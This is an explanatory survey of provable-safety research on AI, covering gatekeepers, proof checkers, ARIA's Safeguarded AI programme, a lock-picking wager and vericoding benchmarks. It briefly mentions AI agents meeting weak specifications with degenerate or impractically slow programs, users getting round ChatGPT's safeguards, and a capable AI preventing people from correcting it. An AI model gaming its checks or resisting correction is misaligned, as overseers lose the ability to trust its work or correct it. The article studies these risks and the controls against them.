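# Early milestones and feedback loops in provable-safety research on AI

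## What does provable-safety research promise, and what would count as an early result?

Provable-safety research is a branch of AI safety that aims to let an AI system act only where a machine-checked proof rules out harm or shows that its probability is below a stated limit. Its tools come from formal verification, the older practice of using computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a program or chip meets its specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several such proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI. Its seventeen authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

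Provable-safety researchers start from a dissatisfaction with testing. Developers test a model by giving it prompts and counting the bad answers, or by asking skilled users to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can reveal faults, but finding none doesn't give much confidence that the model is safe. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Even a good record is reliable only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, unless other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

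### The three parts

A guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI. One is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions. Formally, it is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes. It returns a set because modellers do not always know the odds. One distribution may be enough for a pump's failure rate, but for a pedestrian the model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the proof then has to hold for each of them.

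The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm, to the AI's way of choosing actions within a given world model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first thesis of a funding programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example in which the AI's control must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Such a specification needs a world model because harm occurs in the AI's surroundings, not in its output.

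The third part, the verifier, computes or bounds that number. The system qualifies if the result falls within the permitted range. Dalrymple's thesis writes the resulting guarantee in a form that comes, lightly simplified, to this:

for all C ∈ I: E[the trajectory from C is unsafe] ≤ p%

The guarantee covers every starting condition C in the family I of conditions that could plausibly hold at deployment. When the AI acts from C, the course of events is scored 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The expected score, which is the probability of an unsafe course, must be at most p per cent. The guarantee is strong mainly because this limit applies to each condition separately. A test suite averages over a finite list of questions, and a system that is certain to fail in one condition out of a thousand still shows an average failure rate of only 0.1 per cent. The same system breaks the guarantee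 for every p below 100.

The family I is infinite, so nobody can establish the claim by trying each case. It needs a proof, and people need a reason to trust that proof. A proof certificate is evidence, produced along with a result, that lets a simple program called a proof checker confirm the result. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the certificate 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof that was very hard to find. People who trust the checker need not understand or trust the AI that found the proof, or even read the proof.

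### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a safeguard that lets an AI's output take effect only after the checker accepts the required proof. Dalrymple's thesis describes the work roughly as follows.

1. Domain experts, with AI models assisting, write the world model and the specification. Human reviewers audit every change, since all the later steps take these documents as the truth about the world.
2. Engineers adapt a powerful AI model into a controller for one task, and train it to be easy to verify as well as good at the task.
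3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification within the world model, and outputs a certificate.
4. The checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. If the verifier finds a counterexample, a situation in which the specification fails, engineers can feed it back into training.
5. The controller goes into operation only after the checker has accepted the proof and people have approved the deployment.

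Some designs also test each action during operation, before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a runtime monitor, which compares events with what the world model allows, and a simple, trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup matters because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be unsafe. Operators can also approve the AI for a limited time, which shortens the period the proof has to cover.

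The checker accepts a theorem about the world model, not about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify the gap with a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the specification covers n steps, a flawless proof justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system complies. Over a thousand steps, that is about 37 per cent when ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 per cent when ε is one in a million, even though the proof is equally good in both cases. In their definition, they therefore ask for over-approximation where feasible, meaning a deliberately cautious model that allows for more than the real system can do.

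### Degrees of rigour

Few projects will have the strongest version of all three parts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each would give if it worked, and researchers can use these rankings to grade partial results.

| Level | World model (W) | Safety specification (S) | Verifier (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions lie hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
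| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, as a black-box AI interprets it | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited and tractable properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | Logic on top, with neural components standing for human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
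| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | Human-audited parts that an AI has composed | The same search, using the system's internal states too |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
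| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including outright proof |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

The paper requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The revised text of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* accepts levels 7 to 9, which allows some estimates that become correct only as computation approaches infinity. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

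The ladder grades the rigour of a proof but not the size or kind of system it covers, so a proved sorting routine and a proved national power grid could both stand at V9. *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of ARIA's thesis (Ammann, May 2026), has two axes that fill this gap. Scope is the kinds of system that researchers can model and verify, from discrete software to machinery in an uncertain environment. Scale is how close the verified product comes to real use. A result can rank high on one of these three measures and low on another, and readers can't tell which from an announcement that mentions only the proof.

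### Five links

Provable-safety research can lead to a safe outcome only if the proof search succeeds, the implementation is faithful, the specification is right, the world model is adequate, and people adopt the result.

Proof search has long been the labour-intensive step. Proving even simple properties of software required highly specialised work, and this is where AI could help most. But Ammann acknowledges that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and looks instead to certificates that a machine learns and a checker confirms.

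Faithful implementation means that the system in operation matches the one described in the proof. Programs run on physical chips, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. A buyer who did not produce the proof also needs reason to believe that it applies to this exact product.

A system can be proven to meet its specification even when the specification is wrong. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof answers only the verification question. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice, for example, would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on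 countless facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Designers can use a measurable proxy for harm instead, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises against it.

Critics object most strongly to the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with them a prover would lack accurate enough data about initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to this kind of worry. A proof can account for the model's uncertainty. Every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. And if an AI can reliably carry out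 complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. The last reply seems to overlook that a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might choose, whereas the AI needs one that is right only about the plan it carries out. Machine learning could do some of the modelling, but *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents a vision, supported by partial results, of learned models that a verifier can analyse.

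Adoption is the least mathematical of the five links. Even if the other four hold, companies may choose cheaper systems that do the same job without guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to build verified software, but says this approach is uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI and no substitute for other safety work.

### Milestones, feedback and the general case

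DARPA, the US defence research agency, assesses every proposed programme using the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions that end by asking for the mid-term and final "exams". A milestone is a mid-term exam in this sense, a stated result short of the final aim that outsiders can check and researchers could fail to reach. For example, a milestone could require a controller for a power grid of stated size to beat the current controller on cost, and require an independent checker to accept its bound on blackouts. "A better understanding of world models" does not qualify because it doesn't specify a result that outsiders could check.

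A feedback loop is a repeated cycle in which researchers try something, learn whether it worked and correct it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth observes that most technical fields advance this way and lists ways the cycle can break. Problems may stay hidden, nobody may know what to look for, or the problems may be discovered too late. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory trial would have shown the damage that emerged over decades.

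The general case is a guarantee for an AI at or above human ability acting across the open world, where no complete model exists. Researchers cannot get direct feedback on such a guarantee because the system does not exist yet. Once it does, a failed trial could be irreversible, since an AI of that ability, acting on a wrong model, might do damage that cannot be repaired or might prevent people from correcting it. Researchers therefore have to learn from easier cases. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications call for settled science, good measurements, behaviour that is predictable in principle, an existing controller to compare against, and problem sizes that run from nearly trivial to beyond current practice. These conditions give clean and fairly quick feedback, but they also remove the gaps in knowledge that make the general case hard.

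People disagree about how much anyone can learn about a dangerous system from a harmless one. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) answers Wentworth about a different method, training an AI to accept correction. The essay grants that careful iteration would probably fail, giving it very roughly an 11 per cent chance of success, but denies that anyone can know in advance that it must fail. A harsher reply beneath the essay argues that people who cannot observe what they care about, and measure something easier instead, are mostly not measuring what they think they are. The same objection could be raised against milestones in provable safety. A verified grid controller is the easier thing to measure, and its success is evidence about the general case only if one of the five links could have failed there for the same reason that it might fail in the open world.

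## Which milestones have its advocates set, and how have they fared?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed provably safe AI in September 2023, in a paper that ends with a list of challenge problems and an invitation to help solve them. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesis machine that cannot make dangerous sequences, whatever an AI orders. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro explains that a biosafety board could write a list of permitted sequences, so the machine would not have to judge which ones are safe. The proof would show only that nobody, including a very capable AI, can get the machine to make a sequence that isn't on the list, which is a much narrower claim than "this machine is safe" and much easier to test.

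### Fourteen projects

Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber published a longer list in August 2024. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) contains fourteen projects, which fall into six groups:

- **Specifications.** Better methods for writing them, a library of reusable ones, and translation between formal languages, so that a programmer using the verification language Dafny could draw on theorems from the proof language Lean.
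- **Physical engineering.** Precise specifications for physical systems, a formal model of mechanical engineering, and digital twins, which are simulations that mirror a particular real system.
- **Machine learning.** A library of the standard statistical and learning methods, with proven bounds on what each can do.
- **Security.** Formal models of cryptographic properties, and hardware such as tamper-evident sensors and secure memory.
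- **Demonstrations.** A system that a stated adversary provably cannot push into a stated unsafe condition, a small network that is secure from hardware to software, and a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick.
- **Process and governance.** A working procedure for building world models and specifications, and industry standards for verified software and hardware.

Most of these projects are lines of work rather than milestones. Goldhaber and Omohundro gave no dates and, for most of the projects, didn't say what result would count as failure. When a critic offered to bet against some of them, Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not predicting that they would.

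The two also advised against large efforts to build systems with the tools of 2024. They wrote that a team might then spend a year on software to control one industrial process safely, while two years later an AI tool might produce a verified version in an afternoon. They reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. AI has since reached that level. In their optimistic scenario, someone would adapt an open model in 2025 to write verified software, the model would spread, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. This did not happen. In early 2026 an Anthropic model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's developer rated 14 of them as high-severity.

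Readers of the list doubted its breadth and its schedule. One, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, recalled that the field had taken decades to define much simpler things than "an AI-driven attack". Another thought the programme would take a Manhattan Project-like effort of five to ten years, even with powerful AI, mainly because people would have to change their habits and replace physical infrastructure.

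The machine-learning library drew the most technical objection. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, predicted that nobody would prove useful bounds, because graphics chips can add the same numbers in different orders and get different results. Omohundro replied that a proof can use an interval that certainly contains the result, without predicting the exact result, and show that the whole interval lies outside the unsafe region.

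But intervals grow. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. A large neural network contains billions of such steps, and another commenter expected the final interval to be too wide to rule anything out. Tracking how the quantities depend on one another narrows the interval, but tracking every dependence takes exponential time. Omohundro largely conceded this point. He answered that an AI need not prove anything about itself if it must instead write a small program or controller and prove that safe. The commenter thought such a rule would make the AI hopelessly uncompetitive if it covered every potentially dangerous use.

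### ARIA's three demonstrations

ARIA's first thesis, from early 2024, contains the most careful milestones advocates have written. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, paired each of three planned demonstrations with a sceptical claim it would refute.

The first claim is that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. To answer it, Dalrymple proposed a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems. The models would have to fit together across fields, since a lockdown in an epidemic model, for example, changes electricity demand in a grid model. The second claim is that an AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically. The target here was a learned controller for a complex and important system, tested in simulation, with a proven limit on its probability of harm. It had to perform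 better than controllers without certificates and recover better from adverse events. The third claim is that nobody would use the results, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. An organisation running a safeguarded system in production would refute that.

Unlike most of the fourteen projects, these demonstrations can fail. A certified controller that is safe but slower or costlier than the existing one misses the second target, no matter how good its proof is.

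The thesis also contains criteria for choosing an early application. Besides settled science and good measurements, a suitable field has so far resisted automation because people cannot rely on it, has no unaddressed bias in its data, and would yield benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. It should also offer the same problem at five sizes:

| Size | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| n₁ | Almost trivial |
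| n₂ | Solvable by mathematical analysis, but tricky |
| n₃ | Of practical interest, and routine for existing methods |
| n₄ | At the limit of what seems practical today |
| n₅ | Would transform the field if it became practical |

For a power grid, n might be the number of substations. The sizes matter because a team that succeeds at n₂ and fails at n₃ learns roughly where its method stops working, and can try again the same month. The last criterion is an existing predictor or controller to beat. Without one, a team could report a proven bound and nobody would know whether the system was useful.

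Dalrymple hoped that the demonstrations would change how AI developers behave. He modelled their choice as a game in which each developer decides whether to hold back and use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. Holding back is rational only if the wait is short and safeguarded AI captures enough of the value of unrestricted AI. In his illustration, people at the time expected safeguarded AI to take 30 years of research and capture 3 per cent of that value, and a successful programme would shift those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. These figures are assumptions in a simple model, but they explain why the programme needed results that would convince outsiders.

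### How the programme changed course

The £59 million programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple had planned to bring in application teams last, but feedback persuaded him to start them early, so that people who knew a field could say what the tools would need to do. In their first phase, these teams would collect requirements and draft models by hand before the tools existed. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced that its researchers were leading two of the projects. One would use PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a mathematical model, to check AI systems that automate business processes. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled the processes they described.

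ARIA planned to make the largest single award, £18 million, in the machine-learning area. The money would go to one non-profit organisation, which would adapt the most capable AI models to the gatekeeper's modelling, proof-search and training tasks. Up to five teams were to have three and a half months to write full proposals, according to ARIA's programme page.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general AI companies would soon produce many of the needed skills anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't simply stop. ARIA moved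 the money to the first area, the tools for writing models and checking proofs.

In the same interview, Dalrymple proposed a new showpiece, a formally verified firewall. Many power grids, water systems and air traffic control systems now send their signals over the internet instead of dedicated wires, which exposes them to attackers. Operators could protect these connections with a verified firewall without rebuilding the equipment at either end. Dalrymple called it his leading hypothesis for a "proof point". He was moving toward software because, if AI was going to change society sooner than he had thought, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and feedback loops are much faster in information technology than in physical industries. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks on their own.

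In 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second phase in which some of its application teams would have used safeguarded AI in physical industries. First-phase projects could run to their planned end, and a few could be extended. Unusually for a funding body, ARIA explained the decision by saying that events had falsified one of its hypotheses. The hypothesis was that high-risk AI, meaning AI that people could use for serious harm as well as good, might not become openly available.

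Dalrymple originally wanted to show developers an alternative to the general chat interface, offering a powerful model only through a gatekeeper. This reduces the danger only if the same model isn't also available without the gatekeeper. ARIA concluded that AI had advanced too fast for that, and that the agency could do more good by strengthening the systems that such AI might attack.

The failed prediction was about how companies would release their models. ARIA's stated reasons for dropping the phase don't include any finding that certified control of physical systems works or that it is impossible, so the decision shouldn't be counted as a technical failure. But the dropped phase was the part of the programme most likely to produce a technical failure, so ARIA also lost the chance to learn from one.

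Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director. In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann retreated again, judging that an international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers was now less likely to be reached in time. The programme would instead aim to make society more resilient. Physical systems remained an ambition for when the tools are mature.

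### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA's argument for starting with software rests on a narrow definition of "pure cyber" attacks, which its call for proposals of 20 May 2026 defines as those that consist only of sending bits through wires. Such attacks depend on finding an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If the designers can describe every permitted behaviour and prove that the program never departs from the description, no such input exists. The definition excludes tricking employees, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical side channels, such as clues that a chip leaks through its power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

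People can hope to complete this world model because engineers designed everything in it. According to the call, however, large gaps remain. Chip makers often describe their instruction sets only in hundreds of pages of prose, and two manufacturers can interpret the same page differently.

The call has £20 million and two tracks. ARIA wants three to six "Blue Teams", each with roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. One independent "Red Team", with £2 million to £3 million, will attack everything they build. The work runs in cycles of eight weeks:

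1. For six weeks each Blue Team builds and verifies a component against a stated specification and a stated kind of attacker, while the Red Team looks on and prepares.
2. The Red Team attacks for one week and writes a report, with instructions for repeating any successful attack.
3. In the last week the Blue Team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

At most eight cycles can fit between the planned start on 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027. That is still far more feedback than a grid operator could offer. A successful attack can also show that the specification left something out or that the proof assumed something false, which a proof checker cannot do. The Blue Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for such mistakes too.

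One suggested target, similar to Dalrymple's firewall, is the software that decides which devices may connect to which over WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private connections over the internet. The proof would show that only authorised devices can learn about or reach a protected machine, and that this remains true when administrators add devices, change keys or withdraw access. It would assume that WireGuard's own encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities is honest. Another suggestion is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers. A team could begin with the code that reads incoming messages and checks users, go on to the part that carries several sessions at once, and finally replace the whole server program. Like Dalrymple's five sizes, these stages are increasingly hard versions of one problem.

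The call is weaker than the first thesis in that it sets no fixed test of success. Dalrymple's second demonstration had to beat the uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience. ARIA will judge the Blue Teams on qualities including how precise the specification is, how realistic the assumed attacker is, how well the component withstands attack, and how likely someone is to adopt it. The teams also choose new targets every eight weeks. This is sensible when AI tools improve so quickly, but it means that outsiders may never be able to say that a team missed its target, even if the team learns a great deal.

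Applications closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA planned to notify applicants by 31 July. In early December, ARIA listed no winners on its programme page and promised an announcement "in the coming months". It has reopened the call on a rolling basis for Blue Teams only, which may mean it has found its Red Team. ARIA had expected to review later applications about once a month but now reviews them quarterly. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October as the next cut-off in *ARIA*, a notice for applicants. If the first teams did start in September, they should have finished one cycle by now, but ARIA has published no results.

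### The lock wager

The clearest milestone in the field is a provably unpickable mechanical lock, which is the subject of a bet. In his reply to the 2024 list, Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He predicted that nobody would try to make one, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture, or when someone picked the lock. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one, and Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

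The lock is a good test because it needs most of what a guarantee for a larger physical system would need. Someone has to model the mechanics, define picking, prove that no permitted method of picking works, and make metal parts that match the design. In an ordinary lock, the parts that sense the key's shape also check whether it is the right key, so a picker can work out the right shape by feel. Omohundro suggested that a design might succeed by separating these two jobs, so that the picker would get no feedback by touch.

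The definition of picking is the hardest part to get right. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts would count. Another asked about tools that do no damage but work in some way no locksmith has thought of, and proposed agreeing a definition before the bet. A third objected that finding the right definition was much of what the bet was meant to test. Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds left disputes to an arbiter from the team that runs the forum LessWrong, and agreed these terms:

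- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof does not show that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
- If the locks do exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick them. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half of his stake to charity.
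- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must see the design in advance.

Leaving aside the neutral outcome, Goldhaber breaks even at these stakes with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 per cent. He later put his chance below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much progress someone might make with better AI alone.

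The first deadline is 31 December 2026. As of early December, the discussion beneath the list contains no report of a verified design, let alone three matching locks, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win. That would be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, because he wins even if nobody tried to build one. He had offered to discuss a bet conditional on someone registering an attempt, but the final terms contain no such condition. The result is likely to be better evidence about the field's priorities, since apparently nobody took up this cheap, concrete test of physical verification in more than two years, even with money at stake.

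### The charge of vaporware

Hatfield-Dodds made a broader complaint in early 2025, in a comment on Ammann's reply to critics. He called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a product that is announced but never delivered. He wanted to see a demonstration and said he would be glad if one made him lose his bet. He also objected that advocates used closed, well-understood fields to show that their approach was feasible, but justified its importance by pointing to powerful general AI, which does not stay in such fields.

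Another commenter called the charge unfair because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old, and Tegmark and Omohundro's paper was about a year and a half old. Nobody the commenter knew of had promised a major project for 2024, and several researchers believed they should clarify the concepts first and leave the building until improved AI could do it. ARIA and others were funding many projects that would serve as tests. The commenter conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

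"Too early to judge" was a reasonable answer in early 2025, but it has become harder to defend. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning award and the second phase of physical applications, the parts of its programme meant to lead to the second and third demonstrations. The argument for waiting also depended on AI tools that had not yet arrived. AI can now find difficult proofs, so that argument gets weaker each month, at least for projects whose main obstacle was the labour of proving things.

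Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about changing the subject also has a partial answer in the post he was replying to. Ammann had said there that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She claimed only that it could help contain very capable AI and make use of it in fields that science understands well. Her position is consistent, but it concedes that the approach does not suit many of the areas where powerful AI would operate.

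### Where each target stands

| Target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that proves theorems at PhD level (forecast, 2024) | Met, by general AI progress |
| Verified software replacing most vulnerable code (scenario for 2025) | Missed |
| Modelling and specification tool for non-mathematicians (ARIA, 2024) | Open, with £18 million more and until late 2027 |
| AI models specially trained for the gatekeeper (ARIA, 2024) | Overtaken: ARIA expects general models to do the job |
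| Certified controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation (ARIA, 2024) | Withdrawn with the machine-learning area |
| Safeguarded AI in production in a physical industry (ARIA, 2024) | Withdrawn as a funded phase; still a long-term ambition |
| International agreement on gatekeepers (ARIA, 2024) | Withdrawn as unlikely to come in time |
| Verified security software that survives attack (ARIA, 2026) | Open, with no awards announced |
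| Three provably unpickable locks (wager, 2024) | Almost certainly missed |

Only one target in the table has been met, and AI companies were pursuing it for their own reasons. General progress in AI has supplied one component, the ability to search for proofs, and ARIA had good reason to stop funding it separately. A model that can prove hard theorems makes a certified grid controller easier to build, but it doesn't show that the controller would outperform the one the grid already has. When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, it saved the cost of developing proof search but also lost its planned test of whether such a controller would perform better. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

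## What does a proof checker tell researchers, and how quickly?

AI companies made such quick progress on proof search partly because a proof checker gives fast, exact feedback. When an AI writes verified software, the feedback loop has four steps:

1. A person states a specification in a formal language.
2. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. The checker accepts the proof, or returns an error showing what remains unproved.
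4. The AI repairs the program or the proof and tries again.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed the last three steps for a program that already existed. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 a function in the programming language Rust that reverses the digits of a whole number. The model had to prove that, for every 32-bit input, the function returns the reversed digits, or 0 if the reversed number does not fit in 32 bits. It wrote about 150 lines of proof, and the checker accepted its third submission about two minutes after the model started. By comparison, ARIA's planned contest between Blue Teams and a Red Team will give one round of feedback every eight weeks.

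### Why a proof covers every input

A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. The digit-reversing function has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a function that accepts a list of any length has infinitely many, so testers have to pick a few. A proof can cover them all because it doesn't depend on a particular input.

A small search program shows how this works. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use one that looks for a number x in a list by examining position 0, then position 1, and so on. It should return the first position i that holds x, or the length of the list if x is absent. The proof rests on a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program begins another round of the loop. Here the invariant is "x does not occur before position i", and the verifier has to confirm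 three things about it:

- **Start.** When i is 0, nothing comes before position i, so the invariant is true.
- **Step.** Suppose the invariant is true at position i. If that position holds x, the program stops and returns the right answer. If not, x does not occur before position i + 1 either, so the invariant is still true in the next round.
- **End.** If i reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies that x is nowhere in it.

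None of this depends on how long the list is or what it contains, so the same few lines cover a list of three numbers or a million. The verifier also confirms that the loop eventually stops. Finding the right invariant is usually the hard part, and it makes up much of what verification benchmarks measure.

Most of these benchmarks use one of three tools. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Both break the task into claims, called proof obligations, and pass them to an automated solver, which often needs hints such as the invariant. In Lean, a language for both mathematics and programs, the AI writes an explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

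### A sorting program that loses its input

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output r must be in order:

for all positions i < j: r[i] ≤ r[j]

A program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that only requires the output to be in order. It turns [3,1,2] into []. The proof is short and correct, since an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, and the checker accepts it without a warning.

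The person can fix the specification by also requiring that r contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. It then allows only [1,2,3] as the output for [3,1,2]. Without the words "each the same number of times", it would allow a program to turn [3,1,3] into [1,3].

Even the improved specification sets no limit on running time. A program could satisfy it by trying every order of the elements until one is sorted, which for 20 different numbers could take more than two quintillion tries. *P³* (2026), a paper on planning programs and proofs together, notes that AI agents sometimes satisfy a specification with an impractically slow program when nothing in the specification forbids it.

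A checker reports only mismatches between program and specification, so it is much better at exposing specifications that are too strict than ones that are too weak. If no program can meet a specification, the AI keeps failing and somebody investigates. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole software projects, lets an agent that suspects an impossible specification submit a proof that no program satisfies it. This procedure exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A specification that is too weak causes no such failures and makes the AI's task easier, so a high success rate can be a sign of bad specifications.

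### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested the loop on a large scale. They use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write verified code from a formal specification. In "vibe coding", by contrast, people describe what they want in ordinary language and get a program that may contain bugs.

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. The team took tasks from older verification benchmarks, ordinary programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. They deleted any existing programs and proofs, leaving holes for the AI to fill. Where a task had no formal specification, an AI model wrote one. AI models also translated specifications between languages and compared the translations with the originals. People inspected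 a random sample.

Nine models then attempted the tasks that passed the quality checks. Each model had five tries per task, or ten on a difficult set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Solved by at least one of the nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus (Rust) | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
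| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Bursuc and colleagues also reran an older test, in which the model receives 782 Dafny programs and only has to add the hints the verifier needs. The best single model's success rate rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent just over a year later, a large improvement. They report a rise to 96 per cent, but that figure counts every program that at least one of their models could verify, so 89 per cent is the fairer comparison with the 2024 result.

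The team read a small random sample of the successful solutions. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poorly translated ones. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the checker had accepted the AI's proof of something other than what the original task required.

### How quickly the scores became history

Half a year later, Leo Yao, a student of Tegmark's at MIT, reran 423 of the Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). GPT-5 had solved 22.5 per cent of these tasks in 2025. The newer GPT-5.4 did little better in the old setup with its reasoning switched off, solving 24.6 per cent. Yao then let the model reason before answering, keep a record of its earlier attempts, and search Lean's library of existing mathematics. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 per cent of the tasks within ten model calls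 and 95.0 per cent within fifty.

Much of that gain came from a better feedback loop around the same model, but the model mattered too, since the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached only 57 per cent with fifty calls. On the 62 hardest tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 20 in its first twenty calls and another 22 in the next ten. Yao suggests that a model may stick with its first strategy for a long time before trying a better one. A benchmark that stops after five attempts would count those tasks as beyond the model's ability.

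Results on harder tasks went out of date just as quickly. In February 2026, *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, reported that GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43 per cent of its tasks in Dafny and 12 per cent in each of Verus and Lean, and called vericoding "far from solved". In May, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust, reported that the best model, GPT-5.5, could write an acceptable proof for only 13.8 per cent of them in one attempt, even when given the specification and the program.

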